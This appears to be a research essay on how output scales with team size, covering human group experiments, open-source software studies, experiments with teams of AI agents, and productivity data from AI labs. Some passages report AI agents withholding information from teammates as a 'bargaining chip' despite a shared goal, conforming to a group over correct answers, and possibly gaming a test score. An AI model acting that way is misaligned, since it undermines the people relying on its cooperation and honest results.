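To isolate lost effort, Ingham and colleagues blindfolded 36 other students and placed up to five assistants behind each one. The assistants swayed the rope and made sounds of exertion but did not pull, so any loss had to come from the student's own effort. Students who believed they were in a group of six pulled at 86% of their solo strength. Lost effort would explain about 14 of the 22 percentage points that real groups of six lost, although differences in procedure make this comparison inexact.

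Latane and colleagues saw another possible explanation, which was that students pulling alone tried harder because they had the largest audience, since those not pulling stood and watched. The researchers therefore switched to shouting and kept the audience constant. Six groups of six men wore blindfolds and headphones that played a recording of people shouting, so no one could tell who else was taking part. On some trials, a man believed others were shouting with him when he was shouting alone.

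| Group size | Loudness per person, imaginary group | Loudness per person, real group |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% of solo level | 66% of solo level |
| 6 | 74% of solo level | 36% of solo level |

In groups of six, 26 of the 64 points lost came from reduced effort. The other 38 came from poor coordination. For example, sound waves partly cancelled out, and the men did not reach their loudest at the same moment. Latane and colleagues estimated that, overall, each cause accounted for about half of the loss.

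They suggest that people tried less hard because nobody could tell one voice from another, so a member of a group of six could expect only a sixth of the credit for any extra effort. If they are right, people should try as hard in a group as they do alone when the experimenter can identify each person's contribution.

### Tasks that a team can divide

Team members can't divide up the work of shouting, so these experiments exclude one of the main advantages of a team. *An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task* (Mao, Mason and colleagues, 2016) used a task that people can share. In the experiment, 47 teams of one to 32 people worked from the same 1,567 Twitter messages about a typhoon that struck the Philippines in 2012. Each team had an hour to find reports of damage, classify them and place them on a map. Members could see each other's entries and talk by chat,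 and their pay depended on both their own active time and their team's result.

The researchers compared each map with a master list of 49 real events and calculated a score:

2 × *P* × *R* / (*P* + *R*)

Here *P* is the share of a team's entries that were correct, and *R* is the share of the 49 events that it found. A team could not score highly by listing everything or only the most obvious cases.

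Despite the pay, people in the largest teams put in about 30% less effort than people working alone. They also spent about half as much time classifying reports, which takes thought, and more time removing irrelevant messages, which takes one click. Even so, larger teams scored higher. Each added person seemed to contribute less than the one before, but this decline was not statistically significant. It may also have happened partly because there was too little work left to do, since one team of 32 sorted through all the messages before the hour was over.

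Mao and colleagues then tested whether a team did better than the same number of people working separately. They pooled the maps of randomly chosen solo workers and scored the result. Small teams usually did worse than the pooled maps. But beyond about eight hours of combined work, the pooled maps got worse, because each person added errors that nobody corrected. Teams of 16 or more scored 0.535 on average, while pooled maps from 16 to 18 people scored 0.348. The pooled maps still contained more of the real events, so separate workers might have done better than the teams if someone could have easily removed the false events.

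*Task complexity moderates group synergy* (Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues, 2021) varied the difficulty of a task in which 196 groups of three and 234 individuals assigned students to dormitory rooms. Each student valued the rooms differently, and rules restricted who could live together or next door. An easy puzzle had six students, four rooms and two rules, while a hard one had 18 students, eight rooms and 18 rules. The researchers compared the groups with individuals chosen from sets of three for their speed, scores or efficiency in an earlier round.

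On easy puzzles, groups scored less per minute than the most efficient individuals, but on the hardest puzzles they scored more. Working in a group added a roughly fixed amount of time, because members kept searching after they had found their best solution and then had to agree on an answer. But groups found their best solution sooner than individuals did, and this advantage grew with difficulty. The highest-scoring individuals still produced slightly better answers overall. Groups failed to submit their best solution 14% of the time, compared with 6% for those individuals.

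Groups therefore tend to beat individuals when a problem is hard and the answer is urgent, or when members can correct errors that would otherwise accumulate. But they aren't necessarily more productive per hour of work. On the hardest puzzles, a group of three was about as fast as the fastest individual, so it used about three times as much labor. Three people working on separate puzzles would probably have solved more in total.

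In an experiment presented at the UP School of Economics in the Philippines (2026), individuals working on a creative task tried hardest in small groups, but mid-sized groups performed best.

### The dispute over open-source software

Programming is much closer to an AI lab's work than map-making is, but researchers can rarely assign the size of a software team. They have instead studied open-source projects, whose public histories record every change. Two research groups at ETH Zurich used these histories and reached opposite conclusions.

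*How Much Is the Whole Really More than the Sum* (Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi, 2014) compared the number of changes developers made in each five-day period with the number of developers active in that period. On average across 164 projects, the number of changes grew as the 4/3 power of the number of developers, so twice as many developers made about 2.5 times as many changes.

Scholtes, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer (2016) studied 58 popular projects, each with more than 50 developers. They measured output by how much text each change altered and counted anyone who had contributed in the past 295 days as a team member. Maillart and Sornette (2016), in *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, report that output per team member in the 58 projects scaled as team size to the power −0.86. Total output therefore scales as team size to the power 0.14, so doubling the team adds only about 10%.

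The two definitions of a team can produce different results from the same project. Suppose 20 developers are active this week and 100 have contributed in the past 295 days. If another 100 people send in a few small corrections and leave, the 295-day team doubles while weekly output hardly changes. Measured productivity falls by almost half, although nobody is working less. With the five-day definition, output per person can rise with team size even if size has no effect. Before a release there is more to do, so more developers may be active and each may make more changes.

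Sornette and colleagues offer two explanations for their result. One developer's change may prompt others to make more. Alternatively, a few people may do most of the work, and a larger group is more likely to include one of them. If the share of developers who make more than *x* changes is proportional to *x*^(−μ), the most productive of *n* developers makes about *n*^(1/μ) changes. With a μ of 0.75, the top contributor in a group ten times as large would make about 22 times as many changes, even if nobody helped anyone else. Copies of one AI model, all equally able, would probably gain little from this second effect.

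In *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, Gut and Goldman (2024) applied each method to both sets of projects. The table gives the number of projects whose output rose more than proportionally with team size.

| Method | Projects from the 2014 study | Projects from the 2016 study |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 method | 147 of 148 | 55 of 58 |
| 2014 method, including all periods | 134 of 148 | 42 of 58 |
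| 2016 method | 29 of 159 | 0 of 58 |
| 2016 method, without the first 330 days | 65 of 150 | 11 of 57 |

The choice of method mattered more than the choice of projects. Gut and Goldman found a likely bias in each method. The 2014 method left out periods in which the link between team size and output was statistically weak, which removed many of the low estimates. The 2016 method included each project's first days, when a few founders may upload code they wrote earlier and so appear extremely productive. Correcting both biases doesn't settle the dispute, because output still grows more than proportionally with team size in 85% of all the projects by one method and 37% by the other.

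Gote (2022), in *Big Data = Big Insights?*, uses a larger set of projects to partly reconcile these findings. According to Gut and Goldman's summary, productivity rose slightly with size in teams of fewer than 20 and fell with size in larger teams. Productivity was lower where developers more often edited other people's code, which is more likely in a large team. Maillart and Sornette also limit their claim to at most 30 to 50 people working at the same time. Beyond that, they expect output to grow roughly in proportion to team size.

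### Tests of Brooks's law

Brooks's claim that adding people to a late software project makes it later is stronger than the Ringelmann effect, in which output per person falls as a group grows. Total output can still rise, as it did when eight men pulled almost four times as hard as one. According to *Oops!... I did it again* (2025), Gote concluded that Brooks's law applies to open-source software because individual productivity fell as teams grew, but that finding supports only the Ringelmann effect. Even in the 2016 estimate, the more pessimistic of the two, total output rises slightly with team size.

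In the crisis-mapping experiment, many members of the larger teams complained that there were too many people to coordinate, yet those teams had the best results. However, everyone started at about the same time, so no experienced worker had to stop and train a newcomer. The experiment therefore left out one of the main drawbacks of adding people that Brooks described.

*An Empirical Examination of Brooks' Law* uses the project database of QSM, a company that sells software-estimation services. It concludes that it is "hard to tell" whether extra staff delay a late project. Large projects with large teams did not take notably longer than average. In small projects, extra staff helped keep delivery times at or below the industry average, but this benefit disappeared at about 100,000 lines of code. The harm to quality and cost in large projects was clearer. Because managers chose the staffing,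 these comparisons have the same weakness as the power plant records.

According to a 2019 article in Communications of the ACM, the software engineer Steve McConnell definitively refuted Brooks's law, and people also misapply the law to projects that are not yet late. None of these studies randomly assigned extra people to projects that were already late, so the law still lacks a direct test.

### Human motives and the structure of the task

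The rope and shouting experiments allow a rough estimate of what groups would lose if everyone tried as hard as they did alone. Dividing output per person in a real group by output per person in an imaginary group of the same size leaves only the coordination loss. For groups of six, this raises estimated output per person from 78% to 91% of the solo level in rope pulling, and from 36% to 49% in shouting. The gain in shouting is only 13 points, although lost effort accounted for 26, because poor coordination would also waste part of the extra noise.

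People reduce their effort because they get tired and care about credit. Most of this loss should disappear with AI agents, whose individual work a lab can record. It could persist if language models have picked up similar habits, or if badly chosen rewards teach them the crisis mappers' preference for easy work.

Some coordination losses, such as sound waves cancelling out, have no counterpart in research. Others come from the structure of the work and would also affect agents. Someone still has to remove duplicate and false results, and an agent editing unfamiliar code must first work out what the code does. The time groups spend reaching agreement is easier to reduce. Almaatouq and colleagues suggest letting one member decide when the work is finished, which a lab could also do with agents.

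The largest team in these experiments had 32 people and worked for an hour, while a lab with 200,000 agents would be 6,250 times as large. In the imaginary shouting groups, effort per person was roughly proportional to group size to the power −0.14. If that held for groups of any size, fifty times as many people would supply about 29 times the effort, a smaller loss than a λ of 0.7 implies. But the estimate comes from groups of no more than six.

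The teams also consisted mostly of strangers with no managers and little time to specialize. The volunteer organization that mapped the real typhoon began as a single group and only later split into specialized teams. The experiments may therefore exaggerate losses that an established organization has learned to avoid. They also leave out losses that appear only in large organizations, such as instructions that change as they pass through layers of management.

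## Experiments on teams of AI agents

Experiments on human teams mix the effects of the task with those of human factors such as fatigue and the wish for credit. Copies of one AI model are equally able and don't get tired, so a team of them loses performance mostly because of the task, the communication between members, or the model's tendencies. The controlled studies of 2025 and 2026 measure how fast or how well such teams complete a task. They are relevant to the pace of research, not the growth of firms, but few of the tasks resemble research and most of the teams have fewer than ten members.

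### Work that has to wait

Amdahl's law, which comes from computer engineering, gives the most that a team can gain by dividing up a fixed job. Suppose that a job takes one agent a day, that a share *p* of it can run in parallel, and that the rest must happen in order. With *N* agents, the sequential part still takes 1 − *p* of a day and the parallel part takes *p*/*N*, so

speedup = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*N*)

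If *p* is 0.9, 10 agents finish the job 5.3 times as fast as one, and 1,000 agents finish it 9.9 times as fast. No number of agents can finish it 10 times as fast, because the sequential tenth of the job always takes a tenth of the day that one agent needs for the whole job.

This result doesn't fit a constant λ, the returns to parallel effort. Adding 1% more agents makes the work about 0.47% faster in a team of 10, but less than 0.01% faster in a team of 1,000. Greenblatt and Lifland's assumption that λ falls in larger labs and Trammell's ceiling on useful research effort both follow the same general pattern.

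Amdahl's law assumes that the amount of work is fixed. If a larger team takes on more work, Gustafson's law applies instead. Suppose that for a tenth of the day only one of 1,000 agents can work, and for the rest of the day all of them work at once. Together they complete about 900 times as much work as one agent would in the same day. A lab that wants many separate results is close to Gustafson's case, while a lab that needs one particular result before it can continue is close to Amdahl's.

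*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested Amdahl's law on teams of one to five copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Flash. The teams wrote a library of mathematical functions, analyzed data and wrote code to produce a drawing. Each job had 20 subtasks. In the most parallel version, 18 subtasks were independent; in the mixed version, half formed a chain; and in the most sequential version, 16 depended on one another. For five agents, the law allows speedups of at most 3.6, 1.7 and 1.2 times, respectively.

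When the experimenters assigned the subtasks in advance, teams gained more speed on the more parallel versions of the task, as predicted. In the most parallel version, teams were typically about 2.2 times as fast as one agent. This was significantly below the law's limit, though teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not fall significantly short of it. In the most sequential version, teams were 1.13 times as fast as one agent and used 5.8 times as many tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes.

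Results were much worse when the agents divided the work among themselves. Across all versions, the median speedup was 1.36 with assigned subtasks and 0.88 without, so the typical self-organizing team was slower than a single agent. Agents overwrote each other's files, began subtasks before the ones they depended on were done, and spent whole rounds sending messages without completing anything. The median number of failed software tests rose from 4 to 19. One advantage of self-organizing was that agents could take over work from a slow teammate.

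The experimenters knew every subtask and its dependencies from the start, which helped the assigned teams. A research lab would lack that help, because researchers often don't know the next step until they see the result of the last one.

### Which tasks gain from a team

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams in 260 configurations, each combining a model, a task and a way of organizing the agents. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and ranged up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In some teams the agents worked separately and a final step joined their answers. In others they debated as equals, reported to a coordinating agent, or did both. Teams and single agents had the same tools, instructions and total computing budget.

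| Task | Success rate of one agent | Change with the best kind of team | Change with the worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

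The changes are relative, so the best teams in financial analysis succeeded 63.1% of the time. The average change across all tasks and kinds of team was −0.3%.

Financial analysis suited teams because one agent could read a company's official filings while others studied the news and the effects on its operations. The steps in each Minecraft task had to happen in order. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and finished in three turns. A team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, then used much of its budget on messages between them.

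Amdahl's law can explain why a team gains nothing on such a task, but not why it does worse than one agent. The losses come from communication. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, a team with a coordinator 27.7, and a team that combined a coordinator with direct contact between agents 44.3. For *n* agents, the average number of turns was about

2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724

By this formula, a team of 10 agents would need about 157 turns. On a single agent's token budget, the team could use only about a twentieth as many tokens per turn as the single agent does. Kim and colleagues conclude that, on a fixed budget, each agent can do too little reasoning once a team has more than three or four agents.

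An automated lab would face a milder form of this limit because it could add computing power along with agents. The experiment measures whether a given budget is better used on a team or on one agent that thinks for longer, whereas λ measures what additional labor contributes. A lab needs to know both, because any resources it uses to add agents could instead give each agent more time.

Extra agents also tended to reduce performance on tasks that a single agent already completed more than about 45% of the time. This rule held in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task that the researchers used to check it. The evidence for an exact threshold is weaker than that result suggests, because the study has only six kinds of task. Once the analysis accounts for this, the statistical link between single-agent success and the effect of team size weakens considerably.

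Kim and colleagues estimate that agents working separately amplified errors 17.2-fold, compared with 4.4-fold in teams with a coordinator. They derived these numbers from the text that agents produced while working. The share of tasks that failed rose much less, from 53% for one agent to 63% for separate agents, and teams with a coordinator failed about as often as single agents. Nobody compared the separate agents' answers or voted on them, so a lab could avoid part of the damage by adding a check.

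Kim and colleagues also varied the number of agents from one to nine for two models. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro that debated as equals did best with fewer.

### The price of reading everything

The cost of communication depends heavily on who has to read what. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, studied the most expensive arrangement, a group chat in which each agent reads the entire conversation before it speaks. A chat of *n* agents over three rounds contains 3*n* messages. The second message requires reading one earlier message, the third requires reading two, and so on, which comes to

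3*n*(3*n* − 1) / 2

readings. Two agents need 15 and eight agents need 276, so four times as many agents do 18 times as much reading. This is why the number of tokens grew with the square of the team's size.

Li and colleagues increased the number of agents in a team from one to eight. With the larger models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, accuracy often rose and then fell, a pattern they call an inverted U. Small models got worse with every added agent. To check whether longer chats caused the decline, the researchers padded all conversations to the same length with neutral filler. Qwen's accuracy in abstract algebra still rose from 60.8% with two agents to 72.5% with four, then fell to 64.7% with eight.

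Those percentages come from 17 questions that each team answered three times. The fall from four agents to eight is therefore a difference of four answers out of 51, which could easily be chance. In a different kind of chat, Llama's accuracy in algebra dropped from 75% with five agents to 50% with six, which is harder to attribute to chance. The inverted U is common in these data, but Llama's results in philosophy had the opposite shape, with accuracy falling at first and partly recovering in the largest groups.

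Most organizations don't make everyone read everything. According to Li and colleagues, Chen Qian and others arranged agents in a 2025 study in a network where each passed information only to those next in line. Performance rose as the network grew to hundreds or thousands of agents, although it levelled off. So a limit that appears at eight agents in a group chat doesn't necessarily apply to a better-organized team.

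Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, tried the surgical team, a structure Brooks had described for programmers in which specialists support a single lead. In their version, a coordinating agent divides the work among agents for design, programming and testing, and collects the results. Eight agents need only seven links in this structure, instead of the 28 needed to connect every pair. On five web applications, the surgical team completed 84% of the required functions, compared with 51% for MetaGPT, an older system of agents with fixed roles. The surgical team also used about four times as many tokens, so more computation may explain part of the difference.

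A comparison with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is more informative because both systems used about the same number of tokens. The surgical team completed 85.7% of the functions and Claude Code completed 82.0%, a small difference given that the test covered five applications. Structure made the team competitive with Claude Code, but the team took 34% longer.

The same researchers varied the number of agents from one to 32 and found that tokens per agent were lowest with about eight. This doesn't show that eight is the best team size, because total token use kept rising and the experiment did not compare the quality of the software across team sizes. If a project needs a fixed amount of planning, tokens per agent will fall at first even if the added agents contribute nothing.

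### Copies that agree

A team can also waste effort when its members do the same thing. If ten agents make the same mistake, asking the tenth adds nothing to what the first one said. The team's effective size, the number of independent workers it is equivalent to, follows from the variance formula used earlier for a firm's divisions:

effective team size = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the agents' errors. If ρ is 0.1, 10 agents are worth 5.3 independent ones, 100 agents are worth 9.2, and 1,000 agents are worth 9.9. However many agents join, the team can never be worth more than 1/ρ, which is 10 here.

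Amdahl's law gives the same numbers for a job that is 90% parallel. The two formulas are identical if ρ equals 1 − *p*, where *p* is the parallel fraction of the job, although Amdahl's law describes waiting and the other formula describes repetition. If a lab's progress stopped rising as it added agents, the lab therefore could not tell from the curve alone whether waiting or repetition was responsible.

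The formula with a fixed ρ assumes that agents are equally correlated in teams of every size. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, let the correlation change with the number of agents and set it equal to *c* × *N*^(−*d*). (They write β for the exponent *d*, which has nothing to do with the rising difficulty of ideas.) This gives a law with two parameters:

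effective team size = *N* / (1 + *c*(*N* − 1)*N*^(−*d*))

If *d* is zero, the team's effective size can't exceed 1/*c*. If *d* is between zero and one, the effective size keeps growing, roughly as *N*^*d* / *c*. It grows in proportion to the number of agents only if *d* is one or more.

The experiments tested the law on teams of up to 30 agents answering multiple-choice questions and arithmetic word problems, mostly with small models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. In some teams the agents debated, meaning they saw each other's answers and could revise their own. In others, each agent saw and reconsidered only its own answer. The table uses the law's fitted parameters for teams of the small model Qwen2.5-7B and for a mixture of three model families. The last column extends the law far beyond the team sizes tested.

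| Team and task | *c* | *d* | Effective size of 30 agents | Effective size of 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, debate, multiple choice | 0.85 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| One model, debate, word problems | 0.57 | 0.01 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Three model families, debate, word problems | 0.35 | about 0 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| One model, no debate, word problems | 0.34 | 0.25 | 5.8 | 16.5 |

Bertalanič and Fortuna fitted the law to teams of two, three and five agents, and it predicted the effective size of larger teams with an average error of 5% to 12%, depending on the model. A lab could therefore use a small trial to estimate how much repetition to expect on the same kind of task.

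Debate reduced variety because agents gave up their own answers for the most common one. In the study's model, the loss depends on the number of colleagues an agent reads multiplied by the number of rounds. If each reading removes 5% of the remaining disagreement, a team whose agents read four colleagues in each of five rounds keeps about 36% of its original disagreement (0.95 to the power 20). Reading 20 colleagues in a single round has about the same effect. Experiments with different combinations roughly confirmed this. Li and colleagues describe a similar effect in other recent work, in which agents went along with the group even after working out the correct answer themselves. This resembles the loss of effort in human groups, but tiredness and lack of credit were not causes here.

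An effective size near one can result from agents being right, because these questions have a single correct answer and agents that all find it agree completely. A stronger model, Qwen3-8B, answered 87% of the multiple-choice questions correctly on its own, and its debating teams had an effective size of 1.02. Effective sizes were larger for word problems partly because agents gave many different wrong answers. When Bertalanič and Fortuna counted only whether answers were right or wrong, every kind of team reached a ceiling.

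Debate also affected accuracy much less than it affected variety. Single agents solved about 10% of the word problems, teams that debated solved about 26%, and teams whose agents reconsidered their own answers solved about 28%. Much of the benefit usually credited to debate therefore seems to come from reconsidering. Agents that received irrelevant text in place of their colleagues' answers produced about as much variety as those that reconsidered alone.

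Mixing model families raised the ceiling by 45% to 63% on all the question sets but did not remove it. In Kim and colleagues' web-research task, mixed teams that debated as equals beat teams of the stronger model by only two percentage points, and mixed teams with a coordinator did 12.6 points worse. The weaker models' mistakes can hurt results more than their variety helps. Giving agents different prompts seems to help less than mixing models. Li and colleagues gave each agent its own personality, beliefs and expertise, which changed accuracy but did not stop it from falling in larger groups.

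These experiments gave every agent the same question, but a lab can give its agents different ones. Copies of a model working on different problems don't duplicate each other's work merely because they are copies. The correlation matters most when the agents decide what to try. If 1,000 copies read the same results and each chooses the most promising next experiment, many of them may choose the same one.

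### Agents that don't share

Economists' theories about incentives suggest that copies of a model with a common goal should at least help one another. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested this in a simulated company where agents lost nothing by helping. Ten copies of one model each held some of 100 pieces of information, and each always had two tasks that required four pieces. In every round, they could ask one another for missing pieces, answer requests and submit finished tasks. Their instructions were to maximize the company's total revenue, but each agent's own revenue came only from tasks it submitted. A simple program completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds by always asking for missing pieces, sharing what was requested and submitting finished tasks.

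Copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79% as many tasks as the program, and copies of OpenAI's o3 completed only 17% as many. To find the cause, the researchers tested the agents with software either answering or making all the requests for information. When software answered the requests, o3's output rose to 95% of the program's. When software made the requests and the agents had to answer them, o3's output was 15% of the program's. The o3 agents could do the tasks but did not share enough information. In their written reasoning, they often planned to withhold it for later trades, and one called a piece of data "a great bargaining chip", although the simulation had no market.

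Simple changes reduced the problem. A bonus for sharing, worth a tenth of the reward for a task, nearly tripled o3's output. A three-step instruction to ask, share and submit doubled GPT-5-mini's. A lab could apply such changes to every copy of a model at once, which is much harder with human employees. But it would first have to notice the problem, and a model's scores on other tasks would be little help, because general ability had almost no correlation with the number of completed tasks across the eight models.

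The researchers then doubled the team from 10 agents to 20.

| Model | Tasks completed by 10 agents | Tasks completed by 20 agents | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161.0 | 292.6 | +82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132.0 | 203.6 | +54% |
| o3-mini | 102.8 | 187.0 | +82% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.4 | 81.6 | −3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 75.2 | 121.4 | +61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.2 | 108.4 | +74% |
| o3 | 34.4 | 73.4 | +113% |
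| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.8 | 27.0 | +129% |
| Simple program | 204.0 | 400.2 | +96% |

Five of the eight models gained 54% to 82%, which corresponds to an elasticity of output to team size of about 0.6 to 0.9. The result for DeepSeek-R1 is uncertain because its output varied greatly between runs.

Yadav and colleagues emphasize a much steeper fall in "pipeline efficiency", the share of tasks an agent submits once it has all the information. They report a fall from 99.8% to 73.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, for all eight models, their figures for 20 agents match a different quantity, which is completed tasks divided by 400, the approximate maximum. Measured that way for both team sizes, Gemini's efficiency fell only from 80.5% to 73.2%. The published rates at which agents answered requests are also doubtful, because the rate for 20 agents is 85% of the rate for 10 in every case, including the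 simple program. The counts of completed tasks are therefore safer evidence than either measure.

Even the counts can't be used to estimate λ. Each new agent brought two tasks of its own, so the team never ran short of separate work and no two agents could make the same discovery. The experiment measures what agents lose by coordinating badly, which is only one reason research might speed up less than proportionally as researchers are added.

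### One problem or many

In October 2026, OpenAI published mathematical papers by an unreleased model. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model had received about 4,000 separate problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The papers contained solutions or progress on 372 of them. Work on separate problems needs almost no coordination. A lab with twice the computing power could try twice as many problems in the same time and solve roughly twice as many, as long as it did not run out of suitable ones. But the extra agents would not solve any particular problem sooner.

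In April, Anthropic reported an experiment with the opposite arrangement, in which agents worked on one safety problem and shared their findings. The agents closed 97% of the gap between a baseline score and the best achievable one, while two human researchers closed 23%. Sharing evidently did not prevent fast progress on a single problem, but the comparison with humans does not show how much of that progress depended on the number of agents, because the kind of worker also differed. The result also did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. This is another reason for caution, because many agents working to raise one score may find methods that suit the test better than the real task.

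Automated research systems can combine the two arrangements. *AGON* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs many research projects at once, in more than ten scientific fields, while people choose the questions. Within each project, one agent produces an idea, an experiment or a draft, and a second agent, the critic, looks for faults in it, using a different model if possible. The critic starts without having seen the producer's conversation, which should make it less likely to repeat the producer's mistakes.

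*AGON* also describes a form of duplication it calls the 101st-paper trap. An agent that has read 100 papers in a field naturally thinks of the next idea, which may already be in the 101st. Copies that have read the same 100 papers could all think of the same published idea. *AGON* is evidence that agents can run many projects side by side, but it does not compare different numbers of agents on the same project.

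### What better models change

Newer models have surpassed all those used in these team experiments. The most dated results come from Li and colleagues, who used models released in 2024, and from Bertalanič and Fortuna, who used mainly small ones. Mieczkowski and colleagues used the newest of these models, and even they could not organize their own work efficiently.

Comparisons between weaker and stronger models suggest that improving a model has two opposing effects on teamwork. Stronger models work together better in some respects. Small models could not benefit from the group chat, while larger ones could, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 came close to the limit of Amdahl's law when its subtasks were fixed. But a stronger model can also complete more of the work alone, so it needs teammates less, and its copies agree more often. In debates over word problems, increasing Qwen2.5 from 7 to 32 billion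 parameters lowered the ceiling on effective team size from about 1.8 to 1.3.

Sharing did not improve reliably with ability, but the instructions and bonuses that helped in the simulated company suggest that developers could train models to share. In the sequential part of a task, however, a faster agent shortens only the steps it performs itself and still has to wait for experiments to finish.

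### The test that would measure λ

Trammell proposes giving progressively larger groups of agents the same problem for a fixed time, which would address the main gap in this evidence. Suppose researchers asked groups of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents to make a training program more efficient. If 10 agents improved efficiency by 2% and 100 agents improved it by 6%, λ over that range would be about 0.47. The existing experiments can't provide such an estimate because Kim and colleagues fixed the budgets, Yadav and colleagues let the supply of tasks grow, and the coding experiments used small teams.

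The result would depend on how the researchers allocated compute for experiments. If every group had the same number of chips regardless of its size, the estimate would describe a lab that added agents without adding chips. If each agent brought its own share, the estimate would combine the returns to labor and compute. Running both versions would separate the two. The length of the experiment would also matter. In a single day, a group might have time for only a few rounds of experiments, and extra agents could do little except try more variations in each round. Over a month, a group could learn from many rounds, but larger groups would also use up the easy improvements sooner, so the estimate of λ would partly reflect ideas getting harder to find.

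Waiting and repetition produce the same curve, so the researchers would also need to record what the agents did. If most agents sat idle until an experiment finished, the lab would need faster experiments. If they kept busy but tried the same ideas, the lab could divide the problem differently or use more varied models. Adding groups whose agents never communicated would help measure the value of sharing, as the pooled maps of solo workers did in the human crisis-mapping experiment.

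## Reports and data from AI labs

AI agents already do much of the engineering at some AI labs, so data from these labs comes closer than small experiments to showing how an automated lab would behave. Revenue measures company growth, code counts and staff surveys measure output per worker, and models' test scores measure the pace of research. Most of the published detail comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

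### Revenue growth

The combined revenue of the leading AI companies has grown faster in percentage terms as the companies have become larger. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that it grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and that its growth so far in 2026 would amount to eightfold over a full year.

Growth in the total can speed up like this even if no single company's growth does. Todd puts OpenAI's growth at three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's at tenfold, and Anthropic makes up a growing share of the total. Suppose one company earns $9 billion and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another earns $1 billion and grows tenfold every year. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third.

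The rates for the individual companies are better evidence about size. A company that grows tenfold every year is a thousand times as large after three years, so a strong effect of size should soon become visible. Todd's figures show no sign of such an effect within either company. Anthropic was smaller than OpenAI and grew faster, but it was also six years younger, having started in 2021. Two companies are too few to separate the effect of size from the effects of age, product quality and luck.

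The two companies' youth could explain why neither has slowed. In US Census data, young firms that survived grew fastest, regardless of size. Both companies also sell to a market that barely existed before 2022. Google DeepMind would be a useful comparison because it belongs to a much older and larger company, but Todd's series leaves out Gemini, Google's family of models.

These figures describe the size of the companies and can't be used to measure growth in staff or compute. Revenue affects research indirectly by paying for computing power, and Anthropic gained another source of money when it went public in November 2026. So far, there is little sign that a lack of demand or finance has held these two companies back.

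### Code per engineer

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives the most detailed account of how agents have changed a lab's work. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase. Before Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic's leaders have publicly cited a figure of 90% or more, which also counts scripts and experimental code.

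The number of lines of code each engineer merged per day stayed about the same from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code as well as suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026 as agents worked for longer without help. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

Code per engineer stayed flat while Anthropic grew from a new company into a large developer. This suggests that coordination did not greatly reduce each engineer's output at that scale, but the evidence is weak because better tools may have hidden a decline.

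Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. When code takes less work to write, the choice of which jobs are worth doing also changes. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years, and Anthropic cites it as an example of work that people would otherwise not have done. The fixes were useful, but the company had evidently valued them at less than four years of an engineer's time.

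Suppose an engineer used to finish ten tasks a month, each worth $1,000, and now finishes 80. If the extra 70 are worth only $100 each, the engineer's monthly output has grown eightfold by number of tasks but only 1.7-fold by value, from $10,000 to $17,000.

Another possible reason for doubt comes from a discussion of an analysis by Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. If engineers spend half their time on work other than coding, and each finished project still needs the same amount of that work, even instant coding can only double the number of projects. An eightfold increase would require the other work to have taken up no more than an eighth of their time. More likely, engineers now write more code for each useful result, for example by building several versions of an idea to see which works.

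### Estimates and trials of developer speed

In March 2026, Anthropic tried to measure useful output directly by surveying 130 employees from its research teams. It asked how much they produced with its model Claude Mythos Preview, compared with having no AI, on the projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

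In May, METR (2026) criticized an earlier survey of this kind, which Anthropic had used in a February risk report. METR objected to the survey's sample size and to the coarseness and framing of its questions, and concluded that the results provided little evidence. The March poll may have been better in some of these respects, but it also relied on people imagining how they would have worked without AI.

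*My picture of the present in AI*, written outside the labs shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos, gives a much lower estimate of the speedup in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic. The estimate is about 1.4 times for the start of 2026, rising to about 1.6 times with better models and more practice.

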